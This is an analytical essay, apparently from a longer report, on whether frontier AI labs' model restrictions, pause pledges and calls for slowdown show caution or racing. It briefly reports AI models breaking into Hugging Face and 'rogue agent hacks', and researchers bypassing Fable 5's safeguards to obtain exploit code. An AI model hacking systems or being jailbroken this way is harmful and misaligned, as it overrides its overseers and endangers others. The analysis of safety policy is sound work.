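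But a company trying to earn as much as possible from a few rich customers would not start by giving the product away, or forbid them to use it for their ordinary work. It also wouldn't choose many of its next 150 customers from water utilities, hospitals and nonprofits. A list of the organisations Anthropic turned down would help test the sales explanation, which would be much more plausible if they were mostly poor ones with important software.

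Legal exposure is the hardest motive to separate from caution. If criminals had used Mythos Preview to shut down a hospital, Anthropic would have been the obvious company to sue, so any sensible lawyer would have advised restricting access. One test is to look for precautions against harms that nobody could sue over. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, also block help with developing frontier AI, because Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. No court would hold Anthropic liable for speeding them up, but keeping rivals from using its best model is also good business, so the motive could still be commercial.

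These motives make the restriction less surprising in a racing lab. Suppose a cautious lab would have restricted Mythos Preview with probability 0.7, and a racing lab with a lead, few spare chips and legal concerns would have done so with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.3, so an observer who started at even odds should now think the lab is cautious with 70% probability. Someone who thinks chips were the real constraint could reasonably raise the 0.3 to 0.5, which would lower the 70% to 58%.

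### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

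The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which GPT-5.5 would do without any trick. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

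Anthropic's later tests supported its case. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, also considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The suspension ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and a significant amount of compute to help them.

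The suspension hurt Anthropic, but it isn't evidence of restraint, because the company was complying under protest with a legal order. The episode may even be slight evidence against restraint. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A racing lab would have refused, but so, probably, would a cautious lab that had checked the method and found it trivial, since pulling a model over every minor jailbreak would mean never releasing one. The refusal counts against Anthropic only to the extent that it came before a proper check, and the published accounts don't make clear whether it did.

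Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. At the government's request, it was available only to about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman had told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so the order against Anthropic was not the only cause. But The Decoder reports that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies. Formally, OpenAI had agreed to a request, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* argues that, so soon after the Anthropic order, working with the government didn't seem "all that voluntary".

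This makes later restricted releases by American labs harder to interpret. Suppose a cautious lab would restrict a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and a racing lab with probability 0.2, a ratio of 3. If the government asks for a restriction half the time and every lab then complies, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.6, and the ratio falls to 1.3. The April decision on Mythos Preview is mostly unaffected by this problem. Anthropic was already discussing the model with American officials, but according to The Decoder, the launch is what drew the government's attention.

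### GPT-2, Google's chatbots and gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually plausible text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. By then outside researchers had built their own copy, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Staged release was a new idea, and OpenAI explained its reasons well. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell at the time and the announcement made it much better known.

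Google gave up far more by holding back its chatbots. It described Meena in 2020 and the stronger LaMDA in 2021, but had opened neither to the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two of the researchers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had already left to found their own chatbot company. Google had published papers on safety problems such as false and offensive answers. It also earned most of its money from search advertising, which chatbots threatened, and its executives told staff after ChatGPT's success that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up. Few people in 2021 knew how valuable a chatbot would be, so Google probably didn't think it was making a great sacrifice.

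Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, although the known problems with false answers remained. Whatever Google's reasons for holding back until then, it stopped doing so once a rival had released a chatbot, much as the Armstrong model predicts for a team that loses its lead.

OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss is a smaller case. In July 2025 Altman postponed the downloadable model for more safety tests, pointing out that the company could not take it back once it was out. OpenAI released it on August 5, about three weeks late. The inability to recall a model is an unusually good reason to be careful, and OpenAI did publish serious tests of what attackers could turn it into. But the model was free, so the delay cost little revenue. A Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had also released a strong downloadable model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the delay,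 and a lab that wanted time to catch up would have postponed its release too.

There were other delays in 2026. OpenAI said it had put back some development and release schedules before GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security, following its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so it is left out of this comparison:

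| Case | Voluntary? | Cost to the lab | Reason and release condition stated beforehand? | Does a commercial motive explain it as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | Very small | Reason yes, condition vague | Partly: publicity |
| Google's chatbots (2020–22) | Yes | Very large, but mostly unforeseen | Reason yes, condition vague | Yes: search revenue and reputation |
| First Claude (2022) | Yes | Possibly large, hard to foresee | No, explained in 2023 | Partly: no established product |
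| gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | Small | Reason yes, no pass mark | Partly: a new rival model |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes | Unknown, possibly large | Both, but no pass mark | Partly: scarce chips and liability |
| Fable 5 suspension (June 2026) | No | 19 days without its best public model | No, the government set the terms | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 preview (June 2026) | Barely | Delayed general sales | Reason yes, condition set with the government | Yes: avoiding an order |
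| Delays before Astra (2026) | Yes, after an incident | Unknown | Not in public | Yes: any company would repair its security |

No case meets all four conditions. Mythos Preview comes closest, and its main weakness as an example is that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much Anthropic lost by restricting the model. The first Claude comes next. Anthropic's motive for holding it back was cleaner, but the company explained the decision only after ChatGPT had made it look like a sacrifice.

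The cases also suggest that restraint lasts longest when no rival offers the public the same thing. OpenAI stopped withholding GPT-2 after copies appeared, and Google stopped holding back chatbots after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's nine weeks of restraint ended while it was still ahead, by its own benchmark results, and it expected many other companies to need six to twelve months to reach the same level. The cases don't show what Anthropic would have done if OpenAI had released a clearly stronger model in May, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

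Anthropic has kept some of its restrictions since then. In November it was still offering Mythos 5.2, which lacks some of Fable 5.2's safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Anthropic continues to lose some sales this way, though probably not many, because most customers don't need a model that will write exploits.

### Models that nobody hears about

All of these refusals became public, but outsiders would not know about a model that a lab trained, found alarming and quietly abandoned. Such models could well exist, since outsiders first heard of Mythos through a leak and learned of OpenAI's research prototype only because it had broken into Hugging Face.

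A cautious lab has some good reasons to keep quiet about what its models can do. When a lab announces a capability, every competitor learns that it is possible and worth attempting. Since the Mythos launch, labs also have to consider that an announcement may draw the government's attention, and Anthropic's experience in June probably discouraged them from describing a new model as dangerous.

A racing lab has the opposite incentive. If it holds a model back at all, it does so largely for the reputation, so it will make sure that people know. Suppose that over several years a cautious lab has a 60% chance of withholding a finished model for safety, and a racing lab has a 10% chance. The value of what outsiders see depends on how much they hear:

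| | Outsiders hear of every refusal | Outsiders hear of 30% of cautious labs' refusals and all of racing labs' |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if they see a refusal | 6 | 1.8 |
| Likelihood ratio if they see none | 0.44 | 0.91 |

Because of this secrecy, a lab's lack of public refusals to release a model is almost no evidence that it is racing, and a famous refusal is much weaker evidence of caution than it would be if outsiders heard about every refusal.

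Labs can't fix this by announcing old cancellations, because they also abandon models for ordinary reasons. A model may have performed poorly or cost too much to run, and years later the company could say that it was too dangerous. The lab would need to prove that it gave this reason at the time. Anthropic used a suitable method for a different purpose when it announced Mythos Preview. It could not describe software flaws that developers had yet to fix, so it published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April.

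A lab could do the same on the day it decides to withhold a model, with a memo that gives the reason, the expected loss of revenue and the condition for release. It could publish the memo once the information was no longer useful to rivals. If it filed a memo for every model and revealed only the flattering ones, outsiders could count the codes whose memos it never published. They would still have to trust the lab about whether the model was good enough to sell, unless an evaluator such as METR had tested it at the time.

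## What do labs' written pause conditions commit them to?

A lab that publishes a pause condition states in advance when it would stop or delay training or release. This leaves it less freedom than a lab that withholds a model and can choose its explanation afterwards. Outsiders know what conduct would break the promise, and they can see whether the lab rewrites the promise before having to keep it.

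Rewriting is often the easiest way out. Suppose a pause would cost a lab *D*, openly breaking its word would cost it *B* in lost trust, and revising the promise beforehand would cost it *V*. A lab that cares only about its reputation will pause if

D < min(B, V)

If pausing would cost a lab $2 billion, openly breaching its pause condition $3 billion and revising the condition $500 million, the lab revises it. Revision usually costs less than an open breach because a company can give reasons for it and time it to attract little attention. A lab that also values the reduction in risk may pause anyway, but it would do so for that reason rather than because of the written promise.

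### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. It committed Anthropic to match each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

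Anthropic's pledge had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund quote a clause that allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version made the exception much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if even one other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised to press the US government to act in that case.

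Few readers noticed the exception because it was in a footnote. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

The early versions were at least precise enough for Anthropic to tell when it had broken them. Reviewing its first year under them, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. These lapses were trivial, but the company could measure the delay because the rule set a numerical time limit.

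Anthropic first had to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than by theft, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is reasonable, but the timing gives outsiders reason for suspicion.

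Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards for future models are in the second group. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none, but now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

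Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching and replaced it with a higher one. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out.

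This is the best evidence for critics who think Anthropic revised its policy to avoid being bound by it. On the other hand, Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It was therefore doing much of the work the threshold would have required. A rewrite of this size also takes more than two weeks to prepare.

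### The competitor scenarios in version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next 134 days. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, appears to be the latest version as of early December. In October Anthropic updated the separate list of safety goals that accompanies it.

The remaining pause commitment is in Appendix A, and it depends on competitors. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it either through the AI-driven doubling in the rate of progress or by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. A model that could help a well-funded team build a new biological weapon but couldn't automate research would not qualify. Anthropic promises to protect such a model at least as strongly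 as ASL-3 requires, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to do so.

For highly capable models, the commitments work out like this:

| Anthropic's position | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
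| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A rival is close behind or ahead, and at least one lacks a strong safety argument | No commitment to delay |

If any rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

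The last row of the table describes a race, which is the most likely case and the one in which Anthropic promises least. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic were three months ahead and counted anything over two months as a significant lead, the first commitment would hold it back for only about a month, because delaying shrinks the lead and the commitment applies only while the lead is significant.

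The second commitment requires good news about every relevant rival at once. Suppose there are five, each with an 80% chance of having a strong safety argument. If Anthropic has a 60% chance of getting strong evidence of each such argument, the chance that it gets evidence for all five is

(0.8 × 0.6)^5 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. Rivals' behaviour is probably correlated, since they copy one another, so the true figure could be several times higher. But a single secretive lab would still be enough to keep the commitment from applying.

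Outsiders can hardly tell when either commitment applies. To judge whether Anthropic is clearly ahead, they would need to know what its rivals have in training, and labs seldom disclose models before release. Anthropic concedes that it, too, will often lack this information. Its estimates can also be wrong. In April it expected many rivals to need at least six months to match Mythos Preview, but OpenAI came close on hacking tests within weeks.

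Even an outsider who knew the facts would have trouble proving a breach, because each condition depends on Anthropic's judgement, including whether a model is highly capable, whether the evidence about rivals is strong and whether a lead is significant. Anthropic could continue training in almost any realistic situation without clearly breaking its word, so compliance with Appendix A is weak evidence of caution. By contrast, whether Anthropic had finished an evaluation on time under the 2023 policy was a question of fact.

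A lab that followed the first commitment exactly would behave like the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which cuts its precautions as a rival catches up. A racing lab could adopt such a rule without changing its plans, though a cautious lab might also accept it if it thought its rivals were much more dangerous than itself.

One part of the policy might produce a public record. If Anthropic decides that AI is imposing a high risk industry-wide and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain this reasoning in its regular risk report. It must also compare itself with competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial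 stake in the company. Outsiders would learn from the first report to use this argument that Anthropic had found the risk high and continued because of its rivals. Continuing for that reason comes close to the definition of racing, though Anthropic would deserve credit for admitting it.

Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause for other reasons, and it says it would strongly consider doing so. This is welcome, but every company is free to pause. In his November essay, Amodei gives a still broader condition: Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely, though nobody outside the company could check whether it had lost that belief.

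### The argument that a lone pause would backfire

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defend the change by pointing to a collective-action problem. They argue that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one lab stops to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the lab that stopped can no longer do safety research on frontier models.

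A small example shows what the argument depends on. Three labs are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first. The careful lab's AI would cause a disaster with probability 10%, and each of the others' with probability 30%. With all three in the race, the risk is

(10 + 30 + 30) / 3 ≈ 23%

If the careful lab drops out, the risk rises to 30%. On these numbers, a lone pause makes the world less safe, as Kaplan and Karnofsky argue.

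But a pause by a leading company would also be startling news, and it might lead to rules that held the remaining labs to 10%. If the probability of such rules is *p*, the risk after the pause would be 30 − 20*p* per cent, which is lower than the 23% risk of staying in the race if *p* is more than a third. If competition has weakened the careful lab's precautions so that its own risk is 20%, the total risk of staying in is about 27%, and the pause is better if *p* is more than a sixth. If the careful lab is no safer than the others, the pause is better if there is any chance of such rules.

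The dispute therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is and how governments would react. Williams and Freund think a pause could have spurred action, but Anthropic is pessimistic. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but that the political climate had turned against regulation and the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade anyone. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, and slower laboratory trials finish only after newer models are out.

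Anthropic's other reason is that the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company. Its example is SL5, a security standard from the research organisation RAND meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND says SL5 is not currently possible. But the recommendations that Anthropic stopped promising to follow on its own mostly call for about SL4, the level below, so the example supports its case less than it seems to. Anthropic may well be right that SL4 is too expensive for one company while its rivals do without it, but that would be a problem of competition rather than feasibility.

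Another argument against the old policy is that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is probably true, and it applies to every pause condition in which the lab judges its own models. An outside judge would solve the problem without removing the condition, but Anthropic says no well-established organisation exists to do the job.

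Any lab could use the collective-action argument, because most labs think they are more responsible than their rivals. When Anthropic adopted the argument, it acknowledged in its policy that the situation described there, in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its best-known commitment, the pledge to pause. Its defenders can argue that exception clauses made the pledge conditional from the beginning. Williams and Freund accept that, but note that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky describes the loss of "implied" unilateral commitments to pause as the biggest change in version 3.0, and others argue that the commitments were stronger than he now suggests.

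The same thing had happened before, when many people who believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier learned in March 2024 that it had never promised this in writing. In both cases the stronger interpretation helped Anthropic's reputation, and the weaker one applied when a stronger promise would have been hard to keep. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to check the footnotes first when reading Anthropic's next commitment.

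In an analysis published with GovAI, an AI policy research centre, Williams and Freund say they first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy but became more favourable as they studied it. They still think that dropping the pause pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have drawn heavy public criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators, while a risk report that admits to high risk and justifies going ahead won't cause the same alarm. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after 2023 may now follow Anthropic and weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

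In the policy's favour, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it added risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer the last option, an honest revision.

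The revision's honesty is an advantage, but dropping the pledge is still some evidence of racing. Suppose a racing lab in Anthropic's position had a 70% chance of dropping the pledge, and a cautious lab had a 40% chance because the collective-action argument might persuade it. The likelihood ratio of cautious to racing is then 0.57, so an observer who started at even odds should now put the probability that the lab is cautious at 36%. Someone who finds the argument overwhelming could raise the 40% to 60%, and the revision would then barely change the odds.

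The roadmap is easier to check than Appendix A. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished the system on October 6, almost three months before the deadline. A dated goal with a stated comparison is useful even when it isn't binding, because outsiders can see whether the company meets it. But Anthropic picks the goals, tries to make them achievable and grades the results, and none of the goals requires it to stop anything.

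### Other labs' conditions

OpenAI had added its own exception ten months before version 3.0, in the April 2025 revision of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The exception allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

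Outsiders can check more of OpenAI's clause than of Appendix A, because a rival's release and an acknowledgement by OpenAI are both public. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards without saying so, it would break a clear promise, though somebody would have to notice the weakening. The clause is also narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But while OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its standards in response to a careless rival, it includes no promise like Anthropic's to hold back when clearly in the lead.

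Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, envisaged pausing deployment or development if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk if it couldn't reduce that risk. The test for that level was whether the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below it if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

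| Policy | What would stop the lab | How a rival can release it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards not ready for the model's capability level | An extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | The same | By passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A clear lead, or rivals that are all demonstrably safer | By getting close without strong safety measures |
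| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards not ready for the model's capability level | By releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards not ready for the model's capability level | By not adopting similar protocols |
| Meta, 2025 | Critical risk that it cannot reduce | By making the same danger available elsewhere |

By 2025, all four developers' safety policies included a clause about competitors in some form, though Google DeepMind and Meta may have changed theirs since. Having such a clause therefore does little to distinguish one lab from another. A lab's behavior when it first uses the clause would be far more informative, but none of the four appears to have openly invoked one.

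The pauses labs made in 2026 seem to have had little to do with written conditions. OpenAI stopped some training after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), even though it had given up its pause pledge five months earlier. This supports Williams and Freund's view that the pledge mattered less than it seemed to, but almost any company would stop after such an incident.

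### Calls for everyone to slow down

If a lone pause is self-defeating, labs that believe the danger is serious should want a joint pause. In 2026 they began to call for one, in increasingly strong terms.

On June 4, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. They proposed a system for labs to verify that rivals had stopped, so that nobody could use a slowdown to get ahead in secret. A day earlier, OpenAI had taken a different position, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

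Both statements left the companies free to continue their work. Anthropic wanted an option to pause that didn't yet exist, and OpenAI wanted someone else to decide. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 five days later didn't contradict its proposal, which required nothing of the company in the meantime. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

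In July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. It also reports objections to the letter. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others asked why China would wait, or suspected that the big labs wanted to keep out smaller competitors.

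Sinofsky's objection is too simple if the collective-action argument is right. It also applies better to the chief executives who signed the letter than to most of the signatories, who don't run a company. The signatories in effect concede that nobody will slow down alone, and the Future of Life Institute has objected that no company offers to move first. A lab could move first without stopping, by offering to delay its next training run by 60 days if two named rivals did the same by a given date, with an outside evaluator checking all three. If the rivals refused, the lab would risk nothing and their refusal would be public.

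On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to the first, embedded evaluators. The other two, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide, required others to act. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, agreed with him the same day.

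When a lab signals caution by calling for a joint slowdown, its expected cost is the cost of the slowdown multiplied by the chance that the call leads to one. If the slowdown would cost the lab $10 billion and the call has a 3% chance of leading to it, the expected cost is $300 million. A racing lab might well pay that for the goodwill.

Agreeing to a coordinated slowdown could even benefit a lab. A slowdown that applies to everyone preserves the leader's position, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A company that is behind also has a reason to agree, since it may catch up while the leader waits. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for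 slowdown in AI development*, adds that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. A racing lab would therefore be about as likely to agree as a cautious one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), although this doesn't show that the executives were insincere.

The calls did lead to a lawsuit on September 18, when four people who pay for AI subscriptions accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to make slower progress. As evidence, they cite the September 12 exchange and the July letter's mention of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

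These are allegations, and publicly agreeing with an essay is much weaker than signing a contract. But the suit gives labs a reason to avoid offers like the 60-day one above, in which each company's delay depends on its rivals'. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate such talks, or at least enable them.

The plaintiffs suing AI companies under antitrust law do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking the government for regulation. Antitrust law is therefore a fair excuse for not making a pact with competitors, but it does not excuse a lab for lacking a unilateral pause condition or for opposing a law that would bind everyone.

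### When the calls began to cost something

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was postponing its next pre-training run by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" given how close the companies were. He also wrote that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

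Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought the delay would cost Anthropic little, or they may have valued the reputation it would bring. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the shares may have risen because of those instead.

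Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. Amodei suggested that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. At METR's latest trend, time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and by 46% to 77% in 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait therefore gives up little progress, and the company decides which models it covers. But because the wait has a fixed length, outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had kept to it if they learned when training ended and research use began, as embedded evaluators would.

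Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is in both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top on safety, and that this draws other companies into both. He also argues that Anthropic could lead on safety while in second place in the race to superintelligence.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow AI development, limiting the compute available for research or blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. Amodei wants legislation that takes the second approach, which is close to what Anthropic promised for its own models in 2023.

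A lab that drops a unilateral promise because rivals won't match it, and then asks for a law binding every lab, is acting consistently with the collective-action argument. In March, Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic wasn't pushing for regulation as hard as its own reasoning required, and by November it was pushing harder. But a racing lab could also support such a law while it seemed unlikely to pass. A lab's conduct would reveal more if Congress took up a strict bill, because its lobbyists would then have to decide whether to support the provisions that would delay its next model.

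An earlier test is due in January 2027, when Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress, though he didn't specify a standard for judging it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the middle of that month. If the framework sets a measurable trigger and a minimum delay that apply to Anthropic whatever its rivals do, the company will have a real pause condition again.

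## What can scorecards, laws and insiders tell outsiders?

If Anthropic publishes a new pause condition in January, someone outside the company will have to check whether the company follows it. Few people have time to compare successive system cards or read a 186-page risk report. Most rely on organisations that grade the labs, laws that require labs to publish information, evaluators with inside access, and employees who share what they know.

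### The AI Safety Index

The broadest current scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its company survey is also the main source on testing time and internal use. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and the survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

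| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A C+ is worth 2.3 points and the institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02. (The institute's discussion of the results does give it a C+.)

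Several of the indicators are relevant to racing. The risk-assessment domain covers whether a lab tests for dangerous abilities, how hard it tries to elicit them, and whether outsiders test the model before release. An indicator under existential safety covers monitoring of models used internally. Reviewers also marked labs down for dropping their pause pledges, and one indicator tracks how companies respond to proposed safety laws.

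But the index has no indicator for when a lab releases a model relative to its rivals, how much of its compute goes to safety, how much each release advances capabilities, or whether the lab has ever held a model back. The closest indicator to safety compute covers published safety research. Many of the others cover watermarks, user privacy, military contracts and similar matters, which a lab could handle well or badly however fast it develops models.

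A lab could therefore release every model two days after a rival's, give 1% of its compute to safety and still rank first, provided it tested its models and documented the results well. Several reviewers described the two companies with the highest overall scores, Anthropic and OpenAI, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. That criticism appears under existential safety, which makes up only a sixth of the total score.

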